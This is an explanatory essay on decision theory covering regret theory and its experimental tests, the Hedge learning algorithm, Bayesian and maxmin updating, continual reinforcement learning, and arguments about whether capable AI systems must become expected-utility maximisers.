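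Regret theory appears to reduce to expected utility when transitivity is added. In 2011 Sushil Bikhchandani and Uzi Segal stated a theorem that any regret-based preference that is complete, transitive, continuous and monotonic (more is better) is an expected-utility preference. Chang and Liu (2024), in *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"*, found counterexamples to a supporting proposition. Sugden (1993), in *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, derived a form of the theory from axioms close to Savage's, without transitivity. With more than two acts, the preference between any two depends on which others are available, as under minimax regret.

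A maximiser could still account for anticipated regret by treating it as part of the outcome. "Winning £5" and "winning £5 after turning down £9" would then be different outcomes with different utilities. Bell saw regret in this way, as something people will give up money to avoid. But Savage's theory needs preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including an act that yields "£5 after turning down £9" when nobody has offered £9. As with the print collector's histories, the new descriptions explain an agent's choices only if someone has measured how much she minds regret independently of those choices.

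Regret theory cannot explain every departure from expected utility. In the ticket version of Allais's problem, the 66 extra tickets pay nothing under either option, so they cause no regret and should not change the choice. To explain why people switch, a regret theorist has to suppose that they imagine a separate draw for each option.

### Tests of regret theory

According to regret theory, a choice between two options can depend on which prizes fall in the same state, even if each option's chances stay the same. Early experiments seemed to confirm this. But *Testing for juxtaposition and event-splitting effects* (Starmer and Sugden, 1993) points out that the experiments had not controlled for the number of states in which a prize appeared. If tickets 1 to 30 pay £10, an experimenter can show them as one column, or as two columns for tickets 1 to 15 and 16 to 30. People may give the prize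 more weight when they see it twice, which is called an event-splitting effect. Starmer and Sugden tested the two explanations separately and found that event-splitting accounted for most of the earlier effect. *Regret Aversion or Event-Splitting Effects?* (1995) reports the same result, including for choices where people had incomplete information.

The evidence for cycles held up better at first. *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods* (Starmer, Loomes and Sugden, 1991) removed features of preference-reversal experiments that might produce cycles for other reasons, such as asking people for prices, and still found systematic cycles of the kind regret theory predicts. The four experiments in *Testing Alternative Explanations of Cyclical Choices* found them again and ruled out event-splitting as the cause, but the cycles were more common when people saw a table of acts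 and events than when they read separate descriptions of the options. A table makes it easier to compare prizes within a state, so regret could explain the difference. Humphrey argued that event-splitting explained the effect of the table after all. *Conflicting violations of transitivity and where they may lead us* (Day and Loomes, 2010) then found cycles in both directions within one group of people, though regret theory had been put forward to explain cycles in only one direction.

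One weakness of these experiments is that everyone faced the same choices, which might reveal a cycle in one person and miss it in another. *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo, 2015) dealt with this by first finding, for each of 54 students, a series of sums of money equally spaced in utility, and then using those sums to build options like F, G and H. A student whose Q curved upwards should then have chosen in a cycle, however much or little she valued extra money, but few students did. Prospect theory predicted the choices better. It makes the weight of an outcome depend on its rank among the act's outcomes, and it does not allow cycles.

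Some cycles may also come from inconsistent answers, because small errors can make someone's choices go in a circle when she is nearly indifferent among three options. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used response times to test for this. People usually decide slowly when they are close to indifference, so cycles that result from error should include some slow choices. In two existing datasets of repeated choices between lotteries, 54 and 90 per cent of the violations of transitivity consisted entirely of fast choices. Using a stricter version of the method, they also found cycles that no mixture of transitive preferences and error could explain.

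This is good evidence that some people's preferences really are cyclic, but regret does not seem to be the usual reason. In the most common cycles, people repeatedly accepted a slightly lower prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a large drop in the chance for a large rise in the prize, which returned them to their starting point.

### Regret as a measure of learning

Computer scientists use regret to judge a learner that makes many decisions in a row. Suppose the learner follows one of N strategies in each of T rounds. After each round, it sees how much every strategy would have lost, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the single strategy with the lowest total loss. The losses can follow any pattern, and nobody assumes probabilities for them.

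One obvious method, following whichever strategy has lost least so far, can lose about twice as much as sticking with a single strategy. Suppose there are two strategies, and in the first round one loses 0.5 and the other nothing. In every later round, whichever strategy is ahead loses 1 and the other loses nothing. After 10,000 rounds the learner has lost about 10,000, while each strategy has lost about 5,000. An expected-utility maximiser would do just as badly if she believed that each strategy had a constant average loss and estimated it from the record.

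Hedge, a relative of an earlier method called weighted majority, limits the damage by changing its choices gradually and at random. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives the steps:

1. Start each strategy with a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick a strategy at random, with a probability proportional to its weight.
3. When the losses are known, multiply each strategy's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is its loss in that round and η is a learning rate fixed at the start.

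To see why this works, follow the total weight. It starts at N, and it can never be less than the weight of the best strategy, which ends at e^(−ηL*) if that strategy loses L* in all. In a round where the learner's expected loss is m, the total weight shrinks to at most e^(−ηm + η²/8) of what it was. If the learner's expected losses add up to L, then

e^(−ηL*) ≤ N · e^(−ηL + η²T/8), and so L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

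With a small η the learner is slow to leave bad strategies, and with a large one it overreacts to each round. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives the bound that *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) credits to Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire:

expected regret ≤ √((T/2) ln N).

For 10 strategies and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 107, or roughly 0.01 per round. Four times as many rounds would only double it, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The bound also grows slowly with the number of strategies, reaching only 186 for 1,000 of them. In the example with two strategies, it is 59, whereas following the leader gives a regret of about 5,000. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that no method can improve on this rate of growth in the worst case, although following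 the leader can do better than the bound when the losses are less adversarial.

Hedge resembles Bayesian updating. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) describes Hedge's weights as a posterior distribution, meaning probabilities revised in light of evidence. But Hedge's regret bound holds even if no probabilities describe the losses correctly. An expected-utility maximiser may have lower regret if her prior suits the problem, but maximising expected utility does not by itself protect her from an unsuitable prior.

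The guarantee limits the learner's loss only relative to the best strategy on the list. If the best of ten strategies loses 9,000 over 10,000 rounds, the learner may lose 9,107 on average and still meet the bound. The bound is also useful only over many rounds. For a single choice between two acts it is 0.59, but tossing a coin guarantees an expected regret of at most 0.5.

The comparison can also mislead when the learner's choices affect what happens later. *Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade against a Smooth Adversary* (2026) sets out a version in which the bound holds for every sequence of rewards that an opponent fixes in advance, without seeing what the learner does. Suppose a shop alternates between high and low prices, and its customers learn to wait for the low ones. The shop will record many lost sales at the high price. If it had always charged that price, customers would have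 had nothing to wait for, and it might have sold much more. Its regret could therefore be close to zero even though a constant high price would have earned it far more.

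## Learning and changing one's plans

An expected-utility maximiser learns by conditioning. When it sees evidence E, its new probability for a hypothesis H is

P(H | E) = P(H) · P(E | H) / P(E).

Suppose the cook puts the sixth egg in a jug of water before deciding what to do with it. She thinks a rotten egg would float with probability 0.8 and a good one with probability 0.1, so the chance that this egg floats is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. If it floats, her probability that it is good falls from 0.9 to 0.09/0.17 = 0.529. If it sinks, that probability rises to 0.81/0.83 = 0.976.

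Her probability after the test is on average the same as before it, since 0.17 × 0.529 + 0.83 × 0.976 = 0.9. For any test, a maximiser's expected future probability equals its present one, because if the cook expected the test to make her more confident on average, she would already have reason to be more confident.

The test is still useful. If the egg sinks, she will be sure enough to use the bowl, and if it floats, she will use the saucer. This plan has an expected utility of 0.81 × 6 + 0.09 × 5.8 + 0.08 × 4.8 = 5.77, compared with 5.70 without the test. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, credit Ramsey and Good with the general result that a maximiser should accept free information before a final decision.

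The cook will also want to carry out her plan after she has seen what the egg does, so she is dynamically consistent. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) describes dynamic consistency as the main justification for conditioning. A maximiser who conditions is always dynamically consistent, and one who updates in some other way will want to abandon some of her plans.

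But conditioning only moves probability among the states already in the table, so the cook still can't learn this way that the egg is hard-boiled. Evidence can't change her utilities either, because they don't appear in the formula. At most, she can learn from it which of the tastes she has already listed is hers.

### Growing sure of something false

Suppose a learner watches someone toss a fair coin. She is certain that it lands heads with a probability of either 0.3 or 0.6, and has not considered 0.5. A typical run of 100 tosses has 50 heads and 50 tails. This multiplies the odds of 0.6 against 0.3 by

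(0.6/0.3)⁵⁰ × (0.4/0.7)⁵⁰ = (8/7)⁵⁰ ≈ 800.

If she started with even odds, she now gives a probability of 0.999 to the hypothesis that the chance of heads is 0.6. More evidence only makes her surer, and after 1,000 typical tosses the odds are about 10²⁹ to 1. She will pay 55 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, and will lose an average of 5 cents on every ticket she buys.

Counting the heads would show that something was wrong, because a coin with a bias of 0.6 should give about 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, and 500 is more than six standard deviations too few. Conditioning misses this because it only compares the listed hypotheses with one another, and 0.3 fits the tosses even worse than 0.6.

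Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied what happens in general when the true hypothesis is missing. He showed that, under certain conditions, the learner's probability ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended this kind of result to much richer models, and found that the probability gathers around the hypotheses closest to the truth. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

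D = Σₓ q(x) · ln( q(x) / p(x) ),

where q(x) is the true probability of a result and p(x) the probability that the hypothesis gives it. For the fair coin, D is 0.020 for the 0.6 hypothesis and 0.087 for the 0.3 hypothesis. The difference, 0.067, is how much the logarithm of the odds grows with each toss on average, which over 100 tosses gives the factor of 800.

Sometimes the learner never settles on any hypothesis, even a false one. Berk found that two or more hypotheses can remain in the final set, and that her beliefs need not converge on any fixed division between them. Suppose she watches tosses of a fair coin and considers only two hypotheses, equally likely at the start: that the chance of heads is 0.4, or that it is 0.6. Both are equally far from the truth, and the odds of 0.6 against 0.4 are 1.5 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails. She favours 0.6 by 58 to 1 when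 heads are ahead by 10, and 0.4 by the same odds when tails are ahead by 10. Over a long enough series of tosses, heads and tails will each repeatedly take a lead of any given size, so she will keep switching between near certainty of one bias and near certainty of the other.

A learner whose actions affect what she sees can get stuck in a similar way. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, point out that such a learner's actions may never converge. For example, a commuter might assume that traffic is either heavy on both of her routes or light on both. The main road is quicker when traffic is light, and the back lane is quicker when it is heavy. In fact, the main road is always busy and the lane is always quiet. Driving on the main road convinces her that traffic is heavy, so she switches to the lane. Driving there convinces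 her that traffic is light, so she switches back.

The coin learner could have avoided her mistake by spreading her probability over every bias from 0 to 1. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) describes the general problem, that the real world is not among the agent's hypotheses, as the realizability or "grain of truth" problem. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that adding hypotheses cannot solve it for an agent that is part of the world it is trying to understand. Such an agent is smaller than its environment, so it has no room for even one accurate, detailed hypothesis about the whole.

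### How a maxmin agent drops its plan

An agent who distrusts any single prior can keep a set of them. The standard rule for learning is to condition every distribution in the set on the evidence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* explains. A maxmin agent who does this may lose the dynamic consistency that the cook had.

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, show this with Ellsberg's urn of 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Suppose the agent thinks that between 15 and 45 balls are black. Someone draws a ball and, before showing it, says whether it is yellow. The table gives the lowest expected value of each $100 ticket before the announcement and after the agent learns that the ball is not yellow.

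| Ticket | At the start | After "not yellow" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I: red | 33.3 | 40 |
| II: black | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| III: red or yellow | 50 | 40 |
| IV: black or yellow | 66.7 | 33.3 |

At the start she prefers IV to III, because she knows that exactly 60 balls would win with IV. If she then learns that the ball is not yellow, III wins on red and IV on black. There are 30 red balls among the 45 to 75 that remain, so the probability of red is between 0.4 and 0.67, and that of black is between 0.33 and 0.6. She now prefers III. If she had learned that the ball was yellow, she would have been indifferent, since both tickets would have paid $100. So she prefers IV at the start even though neither answer would make her prefer it afterwards. A trader could charge her to swap III for IV at the start, and charge her again to swap back if the ball is not yellow.

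The problem is wider than this way of updating. Once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the choice between III and IV is the same as the choice between I and II, because both are between red and black. Hanany and Klibanoff point out that an agent who considers only what can still happen must therefore choose the same colour both times. To make Ellsberg's choices, red in one case and black in the other, and carry them out, an agent must let something other than the remaining possibilities affect her decision.

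### What consistency costs

Epstein and Schneider keep maxmin but restrict the sets of probabilities an agent may have. They require a set to be "rectangular", meaning it must contain every combination of the agent's views about the next piece of news and her views about what would follow it. Here, her probability that the ball is not yellow runs from 1/2 to 5/6, and her probability that it is red, given that it is not yellow, runs from 2/5 to 2/3. Combining the two highest figures gives red a probability of 5/6 × 2/3 = 5/9.

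With the enlarged set, the lowest value of IV falls to 44.4, while that of III is still 50. The agent now prefers III from the start and has no plan to abandon, but she no longer makes Ellsberg's choices. She also has to reason as if there might be 50 red balls, although she knows there are 30. The figure of 50 red balls comes from combining an urn with 45 black balls at the first step with an urn that has only 15 at the second. The enlargement also depends on what she expects to learn. If she expected to learn whether the ball was red, her original set would already be rectangular.

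Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency is problematic for this urn. They defend their restriction for models common in finance, where it is natural to describe beliefs one step at a time. For example, an investor may think that a price will go up or down by one each day but be unsure of the chance of a rise. Epstein and Schneider also distinguish the set of probabilities that represents an agent's preferences from the set she considers possible, because the first can also reflect planning ahead. In *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) found that the smooth model needs a similar condition, so the problem does not arise only from maxmin's use of worst cases.

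An agent could instead keep her original set and plan around the choices she expects to make later. She foresees that if she takes IV and is free to swap, she will swap it for III on hearing "not yellow". With the freedom to swap, she therefore ends up with III, worth 50, while a commitment to keep IV is worth 66.7. She would pay up to $16.70 to commit to IV or to avoid hearing the news. The cook gained from her free test, but this agent is averse to free information, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein considered absurd.

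Hanany and Klibanoff let the agent stick to her plan by conditioning only the distributions that support it. Someone who chose IV keeps the distributions with at least 30 black balls. After she learns that the ball is not yellow, her lowest probability is 0.5 for black and 0.4 for red, so she sticks with IV. Someone who chose I over II keeps the distributions with at most 30 black balls and sticks with red.

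The drawback is that her beliefs depend on what she chose earlier. She cannot avoid this by always keeping only the distribution with exactly 30 black balls, even though it supports both plans. Hanany and Klibanoff show this by adding a third option. With the numbers used here, it could pay $55 if the ball is red or black, and the same as the other tickets if it is yellow. The agent still chooses I in one problem and IV in the other. To prefer her ticket to a sure $55 after "not yellow", she must give red a probability of at least 0.55 in the first problem and black at least 0.55 in the second, although she has seen the same urn and heard the same news in both. A person can reasonably stick to a plan because she made it, but it is odd for the plan to change her estimate of how many balls are black.

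Bewley's rule avoids the reversal with less sacrifice. It does not rank III against IV before or after the news, so an agent keeps whichever she holds, though the rule gives her no reason to have chosen it. Hill (2020) argues that no sacrifice is needed, because economists have formalised dynamic consistency wrongly and a better version does not conflict with theories other than expected utility.

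### Evidence that widens a range

One would expect evidence to narrow a set of probabilities, but it can do the opposite. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, hides it, and draws a ball from an urn of red and black balls in an unknown proportion. She then tells you only whether the two results match, where heads goes with black and tails with red. Let λ be the proportion of black balls. The chance of a match is ½λ + ½(1 − λ) = ½ whatever λ is, and so

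P(heads | match) = ½λ / ½ = λ, and P(heads | no match) = 1 − λ.

Before you heard the answer, your probability for heads was exactly ½. Now it ranges from 0 to 1, and either answer would have had this effect. Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993) call this dilation in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*. A maxmin agent with a ticket that pays $100 on heads values it at $50 before the answer and at nothing afterwards, so she would then sell it for a dollar.

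The cook also became less sure when her egg floated, but she would have become surer if it had sunk. Under dilation, the agent knows in advance that she will become less sure, which conflicts with the result about free information, as Wasserman and Seidenfeld observe. Her response is still partly defensible, because a match is evidence for heads if the urn is mostly black and for tails if it is mostly red. She has evidence about the coin but does not know which way it points. To keep her probability of heads at ½, she would have to treat the urn as half black, which is the single guess she was trying to avoid.

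A range can also widen because the agent has been surprised, which seems more sensible. In one of Epstein and Schneider's examples, an agent forecasts a series of numbers and keeps a range for the average of the next one. In a simplified form, the width of the range follows the rule

new width = k × old width + (latest forecast error)², with k below 1.

If k is ½ and the width is 1, an error of 2 increases the width to 4.5. If the next forecasts are accurate, the width shrinks to 2.25 and then to about 1.1. A rule like this would have helped the coin learner, whose confidence grew however bad her forecasts were. But the modeller has to write the rule into the agent's beliefs about the next step, and the rule only widens a range of quantities the agent already had in mind, so it would not help the commuter discover that her two roads have separate traffic.

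### Worlds too big to learn once

Savage contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "cross that bridge when you come to it". *Making decisions in large worlds* uses them to argue that Bayesian decision theory is valid only where one can always look before leaping. Some computer scientists who build learning agents have reached a similar view through practical work.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. In 2024 Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, published the "big world hypothesis". Javed had already presented the idea at Amii, an Alberta research institute. Amii (2023) summarises it as the claim that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, and that the agent could not represent the best way to act even with unlimited data. Javed concluded that promising methods would use little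 computation and never stop learning.

A learner with limited memory might do better by never settling on a fixed forecast. Suppose a machine switches a coin's bias between 0.9 and 0.1 after every 100 tosses. A learner that can count tosses could learn the cycle, and its forecasts would then have an average squared error of 0.09, the lowest possible. A smaller learner can store only its current forecast. The best fixed forecast is 0.5, with an error of 0.25. If the learner instead moves its forecast a tenth of the way towards each result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, its error falls to about 0.13. A Bayesian who assumed that the bias was constant would do worse than this, because she would grow ever surer that it was about 0.5.

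The machine's rule never changes, but the small learner cannot represent it and has to treat each switch as a change in the world. Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025) make this point about agents in general in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that the field's usual methods assume the agent can revisit or restart its world, and that it can stop learning once it has found a best policy. An agent that can never return to an earlier situation cannot estimate its expected reward by repeated trials. They would therefore judge it by a form of regret based on the situations it actually met, not against an ideal sequence of actions it could never have found. In their experiments, current algorithms failed to keep learning.

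Most developers still train an agent and then stop its learning before release. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue that this is a mistake wherever the agent is too limited to find the best policy but receives a reward signal after release. They accept that a program that has solved checkers has nothing left to learn. Elsewhere, the agent's own actions may change its environment, as when a recommendation system alters its users' tastes. The environment may also change for outside reasons, such as the seasons or new regulations, and some situations never arose in training. People may also change the goals they set for the agent. The agent can then adapt to a new reward function, but the designers, not the agent, have revised what counts as a good result.

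Two of the examples are commercial. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from whether users accept its suggestions, with a new version every hour and a half to two hours. Trained this way, it made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a system that keeps learning how to match drivers with passengers. Each match moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible next. Lyft credits the system with more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. These figures come from people involved in the systems. Cursor's figures also do not separate the benefit of training continually from the benefit of training once on users' responses.

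A theoretical argument for the hypothesis needs a setting in which every agent, however large, is too small. Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, had asked for artificial test environments that capture the position of a small agent deciding what to remember and what to discard. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, responded by treating the agent as a finite part of a larger computation, like a pattern on the unlimited grid of Conway's Game of Life. They gave it the goal of maximising what they call interactivity,

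K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour),

where K is the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour. Interactivity is high when an agent's behaviour is complex but its past makes it predictable. Using an approximation based on prediction errors, they proved that an agent with this goal is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning.

That conclusion depends heavily on the goal. The approximation measures how much better the agent predicts itself when it keeps learning than when it stops, so an agent that has stopped scores zero by construction. The theorem does not show that an agent with some other goal, such as delivering parcels, must keep learning too. In the experiment, an agent that observed only its own actions had to keep finding behaviour it could learn to predict. Standard nonlinear deep networks soon collapsed, while simpler linear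 ones kept going and did better with more layers. So even if a small agent ought to keep learning, the networks developers now use may be bad at it.

Continual learning also uses computing power, which the agent has to ration. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) applies the hypothesis to this problem. Designers cannot foresee how much computation a long-lived agent will need in new parts of its world, or how cheap computation will become, so the agent should learn to adjust how much it computes. Deciding how much to compute must then take far less computing power than the computation itself.

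Sutton's proposed design goes further. *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of his talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, describes an agent in which every part keeps learning and each learned weight has its own adjustable rate of change, like the tenth in the coin example. The agent would also keep constructing new features from its experience and setting itself tasks based on them. If the design worked, the agent could learn to distinguish things its designers had not listed, which conditioning never allows. The abstract reports no results. According to *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience.

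## Whether capable AI systems must become maximisers

Developers rarely give an AI system a complete utility function, so it may start out with preferences that conflict or have gaps. Some researchers argue that a capable system would not stay that way, because agents with such preferences waste things they value. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that self-improving systems would come to represent their goals as utility functions. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, set out the reasoning in more detail. The argument has four steps:

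1. If no probabilities and utilities fit an agent's choices, some series of offers will leave it worse off, by its own standards, than it could have been.
2. Losing things in this way makes an agent less able to get what it wants.
3. Developers, competitors or the agent itself will therefore remove the inconsistencies.
4. So a sufficiently capable agent will behave as if it maximised expected utility.

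For the third step, Omohundro relied mainly on the agent to find its own weaknesses. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, observed that markets and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that rivals are already exploiting, whereas a machine that can rewrite its own program could look for every weakness it might have. Yudkowsky's conclusion is more cautious. He accepts that perfect consistency is usually impossible to compute, but thinks people may be unable to spot a powerful machine's remaining mistakes, and so may do best to model it as a maximiser.

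### Paying to go in a circle

Cyclic preferences are the simplest case of the first step. The print collector prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. Suppose a dealer charges her $1 for each swap, which is less than she would pay to act on any of these preferences.

| Swap | Print she now holds | Money left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | A | $100 |
| A for B | B | $99 |
| B for C | C | $98 |
| C for A | A | $97 |

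If the dealer keeps repeating the offers, then after 33 rounds she has print A and $1.

This collector never looks ahead. Suppose instead she knows that the dealer will make exactly three offers. She sees that if she holds C at the third offer, she will pay to get A back. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with A and $97, while refusing it would leave her with B and $99, which she prefers. So she stops after one swap, having paid $1 for a print she likes better.

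In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes a pump that works even on someone who looks ahead. She starts with A, and she prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, even if keeping A costs her $1. The dealer first offers to go away and leave her with A for $1, then to swap A for C free of charge, and finally to swap A for B free of charge. Accepting any offer ends the dealing. She would accept the last offer, so at the second she would be choosing between C and B, and would take C. At the first offer she is therefore choosing between C and paying $1 to keep A, and she pays, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

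She could escape by deciding at the start to refuse everything and then doing so. Gustafsson rules this out with a principle he calls decision-tree separability, according to which whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still get.

The same principle matters for the independence axiom, which many people violate in Allais's problem. In Yudkowsky's version, you get nothing if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, a switch determines whether you get $1 million for certain (setting A) or a 90 per cent chance of $5 million (setting B). Before the toss, A gives you a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and B a 45 per cent chance of $5 million. Many people prefer B at this point, so they would pay a penny to move the switch from A to B. If the coin lands tails, they prefer the certain million and pay another penny to move it back.

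*On The Independence Axiom* (2026), an online essay, replies that such a person can leave the switch at B. Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that an agent must satisfy independence if she carries out her plans and considers only what is still possible when she chooses. An agent who gives up the second condition can therefore violate independence without losing her pennies. Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. It means turning down a guaranteed million at a moment when she would rather have it. Defenders of resolute choice answer that she never had a preference about that moment alone, only about the whole plan.

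### Trading across a gap

The money pump for incomplete preferences works differently. Suppose the person choosing between law and music holds an offer to practise law with an extra $1,000 a year (A+). She prefers this to the same law job without the extra money (A), but ranks neither against music (B). She trades A+ for B because she does not prefer A+ to B, and then trades B for A because she does not prefer B to A. She ends up with the same law job and $1,000 a year less.

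Her preferences allowed both trades but did not require either. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) proposes a rule that blocks the loss: an agent must never take an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. Once she has turned down A+, she can't take A, so she keeps music.

Thornley also shows that the rule never forces an agent to act against her preferences, provided that she knows in advance what she will be offered. The rule could do so only if it forbade some option Y, because Y is worse than an option X that she turned down earlier, and left her with only Z, which she likes even less than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X. She would have known that turning down X could lead only to something worse, so she would not have turned it down.

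The rule has drawbacks. The agent has to remember what she has refused, and her past affects her choices. Someone offered law and music for the first time may take either, but because she has refused A+, she may take only music. She then acts as if she preferred music to A, which begins to close the gaps in her preferences. Thornley accepts that an agent following the rule could eventually act as if her preferences were complete, but only after turning down a wide range of options, which may never happen.

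Surprises are a more serious problem. Suppose the orchestra unexpectedly closes, and she must choose between the law job without the raise and unemployment. Both are worse than the offer she turned down, so the rule forbids both. She would do better to break the rule and take the job.

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, had suggested a simpler rule, similar to Bewley's, under which an agent trades only for something it strictly prefers. This also blocks the two trades, but it causes a loss when the offers come in a different order. If she starts with A and could trade it for B and then B for A+, she refuses the first trade and never gets the raise.

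### Is there a theorem?

Thornley's main claim is that no theorem establishes the first step of the argument. The theorems of Savage and of von Neumann and Morgenstern do not show that agents who violate the axioms lose anything.

Dutch book arguments show a guaranteed loss, but only for agents whose beliefs break the laws of probability. Someone who gives heads a probability of 0.6 and tails 0.7 will swap an apple for a promise of 0.8 of an apple if a coin lands heads and 0.8 if it lands tails. She values the promise at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, although it always pays 0.8. This is a reason to have consistent probabilities, but her preferences can still be incomplete. Yudkowsky thinks the real argument is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which links maximising expected utility to avoiding dominated policies. A policy is dominated if another policy sometimes does better and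 never does worse. But as Thornley points out, the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences.

One critic answered Thornley with a short proof that if an agent puts a price on every switch between two states of the world, and no series of switches can drain its money, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem, but having no cycles is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. The critic also acknowledged that an agent able to price every switch has no gaps in its preferences to begin with.

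Money-pump arguments can still support the axioms even though they are not theorems. Gustafsson uses them to defend completeness, transitivity and independence as requirements of rationality. For continuity he finds only a near money pump, in which the agent pays a fixed price to avoid a risk, however small the risk becomes. In the discussion below Thornley's essay, he objected to the rule about refused options. Once the person choosing a career holds the music job, A+ is no longer available, so she has no reason to rule out A. The wish to avoid money pumps cannot justify the rule by itself either, because she could also avoid them by completing her preferences.

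Thornley replied that he was making a claim about what advanced machines might do, so he did not need to show that rationality requires it. That reply is enough to block the prediction that every capable machine will have complete preferences, because a programmer can easily give a machine a list of the options it has refused, whether or not consulting the list is rational. But the reply does not show that machines will consult such a list when they could complete their preferences instead.

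### An agent as a committee

Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee. Each member has a utility function, and the committee makes a trade only if no member objects. Two such members could represent the two ways of valuing law and music. The committee has no single utility function, but because any member can veto a trade, no cycle of trades can leave it worse off. Wentworth's example was a financial market, which is hard to exploit even though its traders want different things.

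In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argued that the members would have a reason to give up their vetoes. Suppose the committee will receive one of two equally likely offers. The first would raise one member's utility by 3 and lower the other's by 1, and the second would swap these effects. With vetoes, the committee refuses whichever offer comes and nobody gains. If the members agree in advance to accept either offer, each can expect to gain 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. A committee bound by this agreement acts as if it maximised the sum of the two utilities.

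The agreement must be binding because whichever member loses from the offer that arrives will want to veto it. The members also need some idea of which offers are coming. Even then, they may settle on one rate of exchange between their utilities for one set of offers and a different rate for another, so the committee may not end up with a single utility function for all offers. Sami Petersen argued the other side in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), which gives a rule for comparing whole plans and proves that an agent following it can keep the gaps in its preferences while avoiding dominated strategies.

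### Is exploitation worth avoiding?

The second and third steps assume that being exploitable is harmful enough to be worth fixing. The philosopher Adam Bales argued in 2023 that it may not be. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose Bob ranks three plans in the order X, Y, Z, Carol in the order Y, Z, X, and Alice in the order Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Companies would presumably have stopped using majority votes if such cycles ruined them.

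Bales observes that cyclic preferences do no harm unless someone knows about them, wants to exploit them and can offer the right trades. Fraudsters usually rely on false information instead, and consistent preferences don't protect against that. Consistency also takes computing power and development effort that could go into, say, understanding the stock market.

He adds an argument directly against Omohundro's self-modifying machine. Suppose a machine with the collector's preferences considers building a successor whose preferences don't form a cycle. The successor must lack at least one of her preferences. If it prefers C to A, it will sometimes pay to get C instead of A. The original machine prefers A, so by its standards the successor would be paying to become worse off.

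Bales thinks it more plausible that development will only push AI systems towards consistency, especially in situations they often meet and where exploitation is a serious risk. But inconsistent agents can waste resources even when nobody is exploiting them. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. He can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people. If ten such machines are available and he pays for the transplant instead, he saves one life rather than 30. To avoid this, he must spend as if each life had the same price in dollars, even if he never thinks of a price. The pressure towards consistency is strong here because he has one measurable aim and a limited budget.

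### What training rewards

The training program in reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely. Let p be the probability of the action the system has just taken, and z = ln(p/(1 − p)) the logarithm of its odds. For a choice between two actions, a simple version of the adjustment is

new z = z + η · r · (1 − p),

where r is the reward and η sets the size of the step. If p is 0.5 and both r and η are 1, then z rises from 0 to 0.5 and p rises to 0.62.

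In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that reward reinforces whatever computations led to it and need not become the system's goal. The training program uses the reward, but the system does not have to represent it. The system also does not learn to take an action it has never tried, however large the reward would have been. On this view, training could produce many habits, each suited to situations like those in training, without making them serve a single goal.

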